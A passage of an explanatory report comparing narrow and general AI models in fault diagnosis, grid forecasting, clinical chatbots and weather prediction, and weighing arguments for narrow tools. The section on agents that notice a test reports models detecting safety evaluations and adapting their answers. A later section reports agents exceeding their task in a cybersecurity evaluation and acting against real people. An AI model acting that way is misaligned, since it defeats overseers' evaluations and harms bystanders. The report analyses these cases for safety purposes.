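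At light loads, the small network was right about a fifth of the time, but its ECE of 0.71 implies that its average confidence was over 90%. An operator who withheld only its less confident predictions would have let most of the errors through. Knowing the range of loads in the training data would have been a much better safeguard.

Broader training on machines doesn't remove this limit. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy under known conditions but unreliable zero-shot diagnosis on new machines. Good results on clean data may also not hold when faults appear. In *TS-Fault* (2026), TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error of 21 forecasters on clean series, but it, Chronos and Moirai lost the most accuracy when the series contained faults.

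### Questions a forecaster can't answer

Engineers also need to know what has gone wrong and how to fix it. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests models on this with almost 70,000 questions about recordings of industrial robot arms. In many of the recordings, researchers caused a fault on purpose, for instance by putting a foam block in the arm's path or entering the wrong weight for its load. The questions come from 21 templates. A forecaster, which only continues a series, can handle only the three that require a future sensor value. The other 18 (86%) require answers such as a choice between diagnoses, a ranking or a repair plan.

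LLMs can attempt all 21, but six of them did poorly without training examples. These are the two that came first on at least one kind of question:

| Question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the robot doing? | 11.8% | 3.2% |
| What will this event do to it? | 14.6% | 6.9% |
| What would have happened if a fault had occurred? | 45.7% | 27.5% |
| What is wrong, and what should the operator do? | 15.9% | 21.5% |

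Scores in the first three rows are corrected so that guessing earns 0%, but those in the last row are not. The third row's scores are too high because one template was scored too leniently. Newer LLMs may well do better, and the questions can be answered. On a sample from the first two kinds of question, a robotics expert with analysis software scored 96% and 98% before any correction for guessing, and the best LLM scored 71% and 66%.

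GPT-5.1 recognised some violent faults, such as a collision with a rigid object, but never a missing screw. It identified only 14% of the healthy recordings as healthy.

Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM scored between 47% and 56% on their three templates after the correction for guessing. The LLMs' scores cover many other templates, so they aren't directly comparable. An obvious way to combine the two kinds of model is to let an LLM call a forecaster when it needs a number. The researchers built such an agent from GPT-5.1, with Chronos-Bolt, a tool for running code and two other tools. The agent could use them to work out an answer but could not control a robot.

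Overall, the agent scored 2.9 points lower than GPT-5.1 alone, which could be chance. Running code added about 20 points on two templates that need calculations. On questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different, the agent lost 10.5 points, mainly where it called Chronos-Bolt. On one template, it copied the forecast unchanged. The researchers attribute the loss to a weak forecaster. A likelier reason is that Chronos-Bolt only continued the recorded series, because it can't take a description of an imagined collision as input.

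## Forecasting electricity demand

Forecasting electricity demand, unlike estimating engine wear, means predicting the next values of a recorded series from its past values. Demand follows daily and weekly cycles, and much of the remaining variation comes from the weather. Grid operators forecast demand a day ahead to decide which power stations to run, since many take hours to start.

### Reserves against a shortfall

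When a forecast is too high, the operator runs more power stations than it needs and wastes fuel. When it is too low, the operator has to start expensive fast-reacting plants or buy emergency power, often for more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour. If that isn't enough, it has to cut off customers in turn. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) shows that ordinary market prices don't fully reflect the cost of a rare shortage. In California in 2025, judging forecasts by prices alone would have favoured those that were slightly too low.

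Operators therefore keep spare capacity ready, called a reserve. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, size it with a standard rule:

share of cases to cover = 1 − (cost of holding one spare kilowatt / cost of lacking one)

If lacking a kilowatt costs ten times as much as holding one in reserve, the reserve should be large enough to meet demand 90% of the time. Hong and Lee evaluate a forecasting model by the reserve an operator using its forecasts would need to meet demand 99.5% of the time, as a percentage of the forecast. By the same rule, that level suits an operator if lacking a kilowatt costs 200 times as much as holding one. Like QLIKE and NASA's engine score, the measure focuses on errors in the costly direction.

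An operator can estimate the reserve from past errors or from forecasts that include probabilities. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) reports that assuming errors follow a bell curve understates the risk.

### When the weather inputs are wrong

Tomorrow's demand depends on tomorrow's weather, which the operator knows only as a forecast. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters. They trained four neural networks from scratch on about three and a half years of hourly data and compared them with the time-series foundation models TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0, Chronos-2 and TiRex. Each model made day-ahead forecasts over a year for California, New England and an unnamed North American utility.

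With only past data as input, Chronos-2 had the lowest average error in all three places, even zero-shot. Moirai 2.0 also beat all four networks trained from scratch, but TimesNet, the best of those networks, beat TimesFM 2.5 in two of the three places.

The researchers then gave the models that could use them the next day's temperatures and, for California, its solar and wind output. They started with the true values and added increasing amounts of random noise. At level 1, the noise is as large as the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of each input. These are the average percentage errors for California:

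| Next-day inputs | TimesNet | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08% | 2.72% | 2.55% |
| True values | 2.40% | 2.47% | 2.13% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 2.43% | 2.76% | 2.32% |
| Noise level 1 | 2.50% | 3.25% | 2.60% |
| Noise level 5 | 3.72% | 5.65% | 3.75% |

In all three places, fine-tuned Chronos-2 is the best of the models that use next-day inputs when those inputs are true or slightly noisy, and TimesNet is the best from level 1 upwards. Kaljevic and colleagues conclude that TimesNet handles severe input errors better, which is true but not very useful, because an operator can leave bad inputs out. In all three places, Chronos-2 without any next-day inputs beats every model that uses them at level 5. TimesNet's useful advantage is at level 1, where it is tiny in California (2.50% against 2.55% for Chronos-2 without the inputs) but larger in New England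 (2.19% against 2.46% for Chronos-2 with them and 3.23% without).

The kind of noise may also favour TimesNet, which identifies the main cycles in a series. Kaljevic and colleagues drew a separate random error for every hour, and a model that concentrates on cycles can probably filter out such errors. Real forecast errors tend to persist. If a heatwave turns out three degrees hotter than forecast, the temperature usually stays above the forecast all afternoon, and no filter can remove that error. The researchers also added noise only when the models made predictions, so neither model could learn how much weight to give its inputs.

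Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, used real archived weather forecasts, issued at least nine hours before each prediction. They compared zero-shot foundation models with tree-based models that they trained and tuned separately on each of 54 energy datasets. On demand from countries, companies and California's grid, the median errors, as a share of average demand, were:

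| Model | Past demand only | With weather and calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Toto-2.0 | 3.6% | – |
| TimesFM | 3.7% | 10.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| TiRex-2 | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| XGBoost, better of two versions | – | 5.2% |
| Random forest | – | 10.8% |

Adding weather data made demand forecasts slightly more accurate for Chronos-2 and less accurate for TimesFM and TiRex-2. For wind and solar output, it cut Chronos-2's error from 56% to 35%, compared with 51% for XGBoost. An operator should therefore test a foundation model with and without weather data for each kind of series.

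XGBoost might have done better if the researchers had tuned its settings on more data. They used at most 5,000 time steps for tuning, or about 52 days of quarter-hourly data, though they trained the final model on the full history.

### Why another study found zero-shot models unusable

Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, reached a much less favourable conclusion in April 2026. They forecast demand, wind and solar output in Texas a day ahead, using five-minute data from 2017 and 2018. Their average errors for demand, as a percentage of peak demand, include:

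| Model | Zero-shot | Trained on 20% of a year | Trained on the full year | Full year, tested on new zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 9.2% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 12.3% | 5.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, from scratch | – | 6.8% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| LSTM, from scratch | – | 9.2% | 3.8% | 6.2% |

The zero-shot forecasts are too inaccurate for running a grid, but fine-tuning makes TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt slightly more accurate than the specialist models. Their advantage is largest when data is scarce or the location is new. At solar sites left out of training, TimesFM's error rises from 3.7% to 4.7% and the LSTM's from 6.7% to 12.4%. Za'ter and Hodge overstate this advantage, though. In their tables for demand, wind and solar, an LSTM with all the data beats foundation models with a fifth of it, but they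 write that the foundation models often win.

The length of the input probably explains much of the disagreement about zero-shot forecasts. Za'ter and Hodge gave the models at most two days of history. A model given only a Thursday and a Friday has little evidence of how far demand in that region drops on Saturday. Obermeier and colleagues supplied at least a week and found that accuracy kept improving up to about three weeks. They also used newer models, and some of their series cover whole countries, where the habits of individual customers average out more than in the separate Texas zones that Za'ter and Hodge forecast.

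Fine-tuning helped in Texas and in Kaljevic and colleagues' test, but in the FETS benchmark it raised Chronos-2's error on demand to 14.0%. Obermeier and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one series at a time, while its developers recommend fine-tuning only on collections of about a hundred series or more. But Kaljevic and colleagues also fine-tuned Chronos-2 on one region's demand at a time, and its forecasts improved. They changed the weights in very small steps, so the fine-tuning settings may matter more than the number of series.

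All three studies found at least one foundation model that matched or beat the specialists. But only Obermeier and colleagues included gradient boosting, which has won many energy forecasting competitions. The other two studies show that foundation models can beat other neural networks, which is a weaker result.

### Similar accuracy, different reserves

None of these three studies reports how much reserve each model would need. Hong and Lee do this for specialist networks on California's grid. They also ran a zero-shot Chronos model but give only its average error, so their results don't show which kind of model needs less reserve. These are some of their results for forecasts 24 hours ahead:

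| Model | Training | Average error | Reserve | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba | Quantiles, bias limit | 3.86% | 12.75% | +508 MW |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | Quantiles, bias limit | 3.84% | 17.45% | −326 MW |
| iTransformer | Squared error | 9.34% | 28.70% | +109 MW |
| iTransformer | Quantiles | 10.08% | 13.83% | +1,862 MW |
| iTransformer | Quantiles, bias limit | 5.04% | 15.18% | +456 MW |
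| PowerMamba | Squared error | 3.95% | 12.91% | +371 MW |
| PowerMamba | Quantiles, bias limit | 9.01% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW |

The first two models have almost the same average error, so an operator choosing by that measure would see little difference between them. But the second needs over a third more reserve, which for a forecast of 30,000 MW means 5,235 MW instead of 3,825 MW.

Part of this gap comes from bias. S-Mamba's forecasts are on average 834 MW higher, which is roughly 2% to 4% of California's demand, depending on the hour, and the reserves differ by 4.7 percentage points. S-Mamba and Mamba-ProbTSF before quantile training have more similar biases, and they need reserves of 16.3% and 14.9%. Average error still doesn't determine the reserve, but the first two rows exaggerate how far average error and the reserve can diverge.

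iTransformer shows how a model can look safe just by forecasting too high. Quantile training, in which the model learns a low, a middle and a high estimate of demand, cut its reserve by half. It also raised its average bias by 1,753 MW, and the average error got worse. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety". Suppose an unbiased forecast is 30,000 MW and needs a reserve of 3,000 MW, or 10%. If the model adds 2,000 MW to every forecast, the reserve falls to 1,000 MW, or about 3%. The operator still pays for 33,000 MW of capacity.

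Hong and Lee's remedy is to penalise bias during training. This worked well for iTransformer, whose average error fell to 5.04% while its reserve stayed far below the original. But it backfired for PowerMamba, whose penalised version has the lowest reserve of all but forecast too high 94% of the time. A simpler check is to subtract each model's average bias, measured on earlier data, before comparing reserves.

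### Local peaks

*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of model on extremes. The study forecast demand up to four days ahead on 200 local power lines in Germany, serving about 36 homes each on average, and checked whether the models predicted peaks that could overload a line. A quarter-hour counted as a peak if demand averaged over an hour exceeded 40% of the line's maximum.

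The network company can act on the central forecast or, to be more cautious, on the level that demand should stay below 95% of the time. A typical line had 5,470 peak quarter-hours in the test year. Converting the published rates gives approximately:

| Model and forecast used | Peaks caught | Peaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, central | 3,910 | 1,560 | 1,060 |
| XGBoost with past demand, central | 3,690 | 1,780 | 1,140 |
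| Chronos-2, 95% level | 5,360 | 110 | 8,620 |
| XGBoost with past demand, 95% level | 5,230 | 240 | 6,840 |

With central forecasts, Chronos-2 misses fewer peaks and raises fewer false alarms. At the cautious level, it still misses fewer peaks but raises about 1,800 more false alarms, so the better model depends on how serious an overload would be. Both models avoid missed peaks largely by overpredicting demand, much as the inflated forecasts in California did.

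Chronos-2's uncertainty estimates were also more accurate than XGBoost's. Its 90% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes, compared with 81% for XGBoost. Chronos-Bolt is also a foundation model, but its intervals contained only 62%. Every model's intervals were less accurate during peaks, and Chronos-2's average error at consumption peaks was nearly twice its overall error.

These results provide little evidence of how the models would perform in emergencies. The peaks make up about 16% of the year, and even when predicting demand on the fourth day, the models received weather forecasts made only one to three hours ahead. The models also don't directly provide the 99.5% level that Hong and Lee use. Chronos-2's highest level is 99%, and the highest for TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex is 90%, so an operator would have to estimate higher levels from past errors.

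### Heatwaves, cold snaps and other rare days

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri drove heating demand in Texas to a record and knocked out power stations and sensors. Millions of people lost power in a blackout that lasted days. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that benchmarks based on average error don't test for such events.

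There is little evidence on how the two kinds of model compare on such days. None of the benchmarks above reports separate results for heatwaves or cold snaps. Za'ter and Hodge's data end before Uri, and Obermeier and colleagues tested each quarter-hourly series on only about 47 days. Kaljevic and colleagues tested on full years but reported only averages.

There is a little more evidence on specialist models. Hong and Lee found that forecast errors in California were only 3.4% larger than usual above 30°C, though very large errors became more common at both temperature extremes. They also compare their best model's average error of 3.68% with the grid operator's 4.55% error during the July 2024 heatwave, when the operator's forecast missed the peak by 3,211 MW. This comparison is unfair to the operator because the model's average comes mostly from ordinary days.

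Both kinds of model have predictable weaknesses in extreme heat. A boosted-tree model that predicts demand directly can't forecast much above the highest demand in its training data. A foundation model can, but if its input covers only the last three weeks, that input will contain no example of how this grid responds to 40°C when the first heatwave of summer arrives, even though three weeks may be enough for a good average error. A specialist trained on several years has examples from earlier summers in its training data. Weather forecasts may also be less reliable in record heat, which would affect both kinds of model.

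Recent data can matter a lot when conditions change. Yao and colleagues forecast the power use of a computing cluster whose activity had risen partway through the training period. LightGBM's 90% intervals for the next day contained only 63% of the outcomes. Correcting them with errors from the previous two weeks raised this to 87%. A small specialist network that took the last 24 hours as input reached 88% without any correction. Foundation models also use recent data, so they might also adapt, but Yao and colleagues didn't test one. In a sudden cold snap after two weeks of mild weather, the correction would have little relevant data.

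Zhao and colleagues propose adding artificial events to real data, such as a surge in demand combined with failing sensors, and making them more severe until a model fails. An operator could then compare both kinds of model on the same emergency. The result would depend on how realistic the invented emergency was, so a useful first test would be to replay the worst days in the grid's own records, using the weather forecasts available at the time.

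## The argument for preferring narrow tools

In the comparisons so far, whether a narrow or a general model is more accurate depends on the task, the data and the number of labelled examples. Some writers argue that operators should still choose a narrow tool where one will do the job, because it is easier to show that a narrow tool is safe. Three texts make versions of this argument, but they differ in what they would restrict.

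Relins and Birks, writing about policing, make the clearest case for narrow tools. They recommend that a police force use a narrow tool wherever one can solve the problem and the force has the data, methods and expertise to build it. They say a force that chooses a general-purpose model instead should record why no narrow tool would do. They also want forces to stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers know how to test them on specific police tasks.

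Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry about people losing control of future AI agents. They list ways to make an agent less dangerous: give it narrow knowledge, restrict its actions, let it plan only a short way ahead, and have a second AI check its proposed actions. But their main proposal is a general system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and attach probabilities to its answers on any subject, but would have no goals and take no actions.

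*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes "Tool AI". Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability. He worries least about systems with only one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions by itself or AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person but does nothing else. He thinks that systems with two need serious precautions, and that nobody should build one with all three until they can guarantee that it is safe.

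Only Relins and Birks, then, defend narrow models as such. Taken together, the case for narrow tools rests on four claims:

1. A bounded task makes the error rate measurable.
2. A simple or well-understood mechanism makes failures foreseeable.
3. Limited actions limit the harm.
4. Choosing a narrow tool costs little accuracy.

### Measuring the error rate

To build a narrow tool, developers must decide what counts as a right answer, collect labelled examples and train the model to match them. Relins and Birks point out that this work also lets developers measure the tool's error rate and break it down by age or ethnicity. Someone who uses an LLM can skip these steps and write a prompt. If the LLM then writes an assessment of a suspect, there is no agreed right answer to compare it with.

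But this difficulty comes from open-ended output, not from broad training. MedJev's probabilities of death were as easy to score as XGBoost's.

Narrow tools have one advantage in measurement, which is that training one requires labelled cases, and the developer can set some of these aside for testing. A clinic with no labelled cases can start using an LLM the same day, but the clinic won't know how often the LLM is wrong about its patients.

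Relins and Birks also think that findings about a narrow tool carry over from one place to another, because the task stays the same. The Epic sepsis model is a counterexample, since its accuracy varied widely between hospitals that used it for the same task.

### Medical chatbots that only look narrow

A product that covers a single subject does not necessarily use a narrow model. Doctors ask OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI about treatments and drugs, and OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its tool. Both products run on LLMs and write free text, so their output is not narrow even though they specialise in medicine.

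In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of these two tools with three general LLMs. The researchers came from the University of Texas at Austin and NYU Langone, the hospital system that trained Lang1. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on two of the study's three tests, each with 500 items. MedQA has questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and HealthBench measures agreement with expert clinicians on a 100-point scale.

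| Model | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions, which could easily be chance. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger. For the third test, the researchers took 100 questions from doctors' real queries to LLMs, and 12 doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general LLMs again got higher ratings. The two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

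*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute the study started. Peer reviewers objected that general LLMs learn the answers to public test questions during training. A panel of three AI models had also marked the answers on the first two tests. The researchers added the doctors' ratings in response, and two outside experts found these the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, still thought the ratings favoured general LLMs because those models write more fluently.

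UpToDate also objected that the study had a small sample, couldn't be reproduced, and had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The researchers published only some of the 100 questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying the researchers hadn't disclosed that they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stands by it and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. A later preprint found OpenEvidence better than the general LLMs, but the company helped collect the data and paid the doctors who rated the answers.

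The two sides still disagree after 1,100 test items, and neither study measured whether patients did better. This supports Relins and Birks's worry about open-ended text. It also supports their view that packaging a model for a particular field doesn't make it narrow, because a hospital that buys a "clinical" chatbot has the same measurement problem as one that uses a general LLM.

Training for the exact task seems to help more than training on medicine in general. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most medical LLMs did no better than several general ones on questions about HIV. The models also differed in age and size, so this doesn't show that medical training is useless. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a 0.1-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on one hospital's data sorted patients' requests better than either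 a general or a medical LLM. That model is a narrow tool in that it only classifies requests, but the comparison is uneven because neither LLM had any examples from the hospital.

### Agents that notice a test

Testing a general agent is also difficult because the agent may notice the test. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then give the answers that evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, also reports that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

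A good test result can be much weaker evidence if the agent suspected it was being tested. Suppose an agent behaves well in all 300 of its test runs. Normally this would show, with 95% confidence, that it misbehaves in less than 1% of cases. But if it suspected a test in 90% of the runs (an invented figure), only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 30 good runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 10%.

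The 10% is a worst case. An agent can suspect a test and still act as it would in real use, and it may also suspect a test when there isn't one. The test results alone can't show which of these is true, and more tests of the same kind don't help much if the agent recognises them too.

The problem is much smaller for an LLM that returns one probability per patient. A hospital can run it silently on current patients, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. The input is the same as in real use, so it contains no clue that the model is being tested. A gradient boosting model is even safer here because it receives only columns of measurements. But a silent test can't fully evaluate an agent that orders blood tests or sends messages, since nobody would carry out the orders or answer the messages.

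### Record-breaking weather

The claim about mechanisms is that people who know how a system works can tell where it will fail. A good test of this is a dispute about weather forecasts that ran through most of 2026. It concerned how physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations of its motion step by step, compare with neural networks that learned to forecast from past weather. Both are specialist systems, so the dispute does not test narrow models against general ones.

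Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. This training data contains no temperatures above the local record, whereas the equations of motion still apply above it. One would therefore expect AI models to do worse on unprecedented weather.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, there were 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately.

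GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang describes this as an implicit ceiling at the extremes already observed, which physics-based models don't have.

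#### The objection to the scoring

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, that much of this result came from the scoring. Developers train these AI models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C, the best forecast by that measure is 40°C. If the record is 41°C, then on days that break it the temperature is 42°C and the forecast is two degrees too low, even though nobody could have made a better one. Selecting days that break the record by more makes the error larger still, so growing errors don't prove that the model has a ceiling.

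Statisticians call the wider problem the forecaster's dilemma. Scoring forecasts only on days with an extreme event leaves false alarms unpenalized, so a forecaster can score well by always predicting extremes. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also compared only the cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

To get around the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The last column gives the improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble for predicting records three days ahead.

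| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records, because selecting records also selects for unexpected outcomes. The physics ensemble still missed far more than either AI model, mostly because it was poorly calibrated. A simple correction fitted to earlier forecasts reduced its misses to the AI models' level, much as recalibration fixed MedJev's probabilities of death. But the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records.

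The AI models' lead is smaller in measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 62–63% of heat records exceeded every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 50–52% for the AI models.

#### Misses and false alarms

The forecaster's dilemma explains why the AI models' errors grew with the margin, but not why HRES had smaller ones. HRES is a single simulation, so in the example above it would give 38, 40 or 42°C with equal probability. On the days that reach 42°C, its root mean squared error would be 2.6 degrees, more than the 2 degrees from forecasting the average. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the physics ensemble's average in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random simulation would be above it about half the time.

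For heat, one advantage was a tendency to forecast too many records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted hits and misses for 2022. (This is the same Zhang, now working with critics of the earlier scoring.) For every 100 heat records that occurred, their rates work out as:

| Model | Forecast correctly | Missed | False alarms |
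|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES looks best when the evaluation covers only record-breaking events. It looks worse than all three AI models at longer lead times when the score also includes false alarms. That score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, but a city that opens cooling centres during a heatwave would probably want the opposite weighting.

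Biegert and colleagues also found that the forecasts contained roughly as much information about extremes as each other, and that most of the difference between them was in calibration. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated every forecast in the same way before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi were then the most informative in most settings, including for record-breaking events.

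Zhang and colleagues' result has held up best for wind. HRES forecast about the right number of wind records in 2022, so a tendency to forecast too high can't explain its smaller errors. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2020 forecasts and found that HRES kept its lead on observed wind records whichever dataset was used as the truth, but that the ranking for temperature changed depending on the dataset.

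#### What knowing the mechanism was worth

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four AI ensembles against the physics ensemble in 2022. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles predicted heat and cold better at almost every lead time, even for temperatures well beyond the old records. For wind, only one of the four outperformed the physics ensemble at every lead time and every margin beyond the old records.

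Van Velthoven and colleagues' findings about the physics ensemble are harder to reconcile with those of Wessel and colleagues. Both groups studied the same ensemble in the same year. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, since 48% more occurred than its probabilities implied. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, two days ahead, it forecast the most extreme heat records about eight times too often, though only 28 such cases occurred.

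The groups used different grids, different margins and different datasets to represent the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues used the starting conditions of the HRES forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 were in both. When they switched to ERA5, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent.

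Meteorologists wrote the equations in the physics-based model, but they still can't tell from them whether it will predict too many records or too few. Newer AI ensembles did not hit a ceiling when predicting temperature, although it was reasonable to guess that AI models would. One year of data can't rule out a ceiling for rarer events, and the wind results suggest that one is still possible.

Knowing the mechanism helps more when it reveals a specific gap, as with the faint fault signal in lightly loaded motors or the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model. In both cases, people knew what to test because they understood the inputs. An operator can reason about an LLM's inputs in the same way, though free text makes them much harder to list.

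### Limits on what a system can do

AISI's own tests showed the value of restricting what AI agents can do. In August 2026, it reported that agents had gone beyond their task in a cybersecurity evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI responded by pausing its riskiest evaluations, tightening its controls on internet access and monitoring runs as they happened (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An agent without an internet connection can't attack anyone online, so removing the connection works as a safeguard even if nobody understands the model.

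This claim has the strongest support of the four, but it concerns how freely a system can act rather than how narrow it is. An LLM that can only return a probability can no more send messages than XGBoost can, while a narrow bidding bot with a large budget could lose a lot of money before anyone noticed.

Aguirre wants guarantees for any system that acts by itself, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can always switch the program off, and he hopes AI will extend such proofs to much larger programs. For now, a proof is more realistic for the software around a model than for the model itself. Ant could perhaps prove that its system never acts on more than 0.5% of payments, but not that the model picks the right ones.

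Restricting a model to predictions also does not prevent people from doing harm when they rely on it. If the model underestimates a patient's risk, the patient may get no visit, even though the model took no action. Relins and Birks give the example of a supervisor who uses an AI summary of an incident, seemingly a minor convenience, to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern.

Predictions can change the events they are about. Bengio and colleagues mention an election forecast that influences the vote, and suggest asking the model what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. This question is useful on a hospital ward, where staff want to know who would die without extra care. But the answers are hard to check, because the patients with the highest predicted risk get that care.

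### The cost in accuracy, and tasks with no narrow tool

Aguirre writes that by giving up superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". Some of the most capable AI systems are already fairly narrow, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, and researchers can use them to speed up their work. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss. Nobody can test a claim about the whole future of AI, but for present-day predictions, how much we lose by using a narrow tool depends on the task.

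A hospital with hundreds of thousands of labelled notes can train its own model without losing accuracy, and so can an airline whose engines fly in varied conditions. A bank that stays with CatBoost predicts loan defaults slightly less accurately. The loss of accuracy is larger where labels are scarce.

Lower accuracy itself reduces safety. On a typical German power line in Kaas and colleagues' test, XGBoost's central forecast missed about 220 more quarter-hours of peak demand a year than Chronos-2's and raised about 80 more false alarms. A network company that prefers XGBoost because it is easier to inspect should be able to explain how inspection prevents more harm than those extra errors cause.

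Many tasks have no narrow tool. Relins and Birks accept that the training data may not exist or the tool may cost too much. In the robot-arm benchmark, time-series forecasters could attempt only three of the 21 kinds of question. Where no narrow tool exists, the alternative to a general model is a person working without one, and people also make mistakes, like the clinicians who overestimated the chance of pneumonia. Whether a pause on general models makes people safer depends on how well staff do the job alone, and a police force could measure that before deciding.

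Narrow tools have also failed repeatedly. Relins and Birks cite several failures from criminal justice and related work, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Outsiders could show this because the task had right answers, which fits the claim about measurement. But the companies still sold the software before outsiders showed these errors.

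Relins and Birks add that narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough in use for regulators and auditors to keep up with them. This argument seems weak, because a tool built once can be used widely. Epic's first sepsis model was a single narrow tool, and hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders published a test of it.

### When tools become agents

Even if each tool is safe, people may join tools together and let the combined system act. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that they will have strong reasons to do so. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that let the software act will tend to outcompete those that don't. Acting also improves prediction. A system that can order a lactate test will usually know more about a patient than one that has to wait for a doctor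 to order it.

The second reason doesn't always hold in practice. GPT-5.1 did no better overall on the robot-arm questions with tools than without, though an agent that used them well might benefit. The economic reason doesn't depend on such details.

Aguirre disagrees with Relins and Birks about how combining tools affects safety. Relins and Birks would treat a whole system as general-purpose if a general model performs any step in it. Aguirre thinks people can combine AI components with ordinary software into a system that is powerful as a whole but humans can monitor and control.

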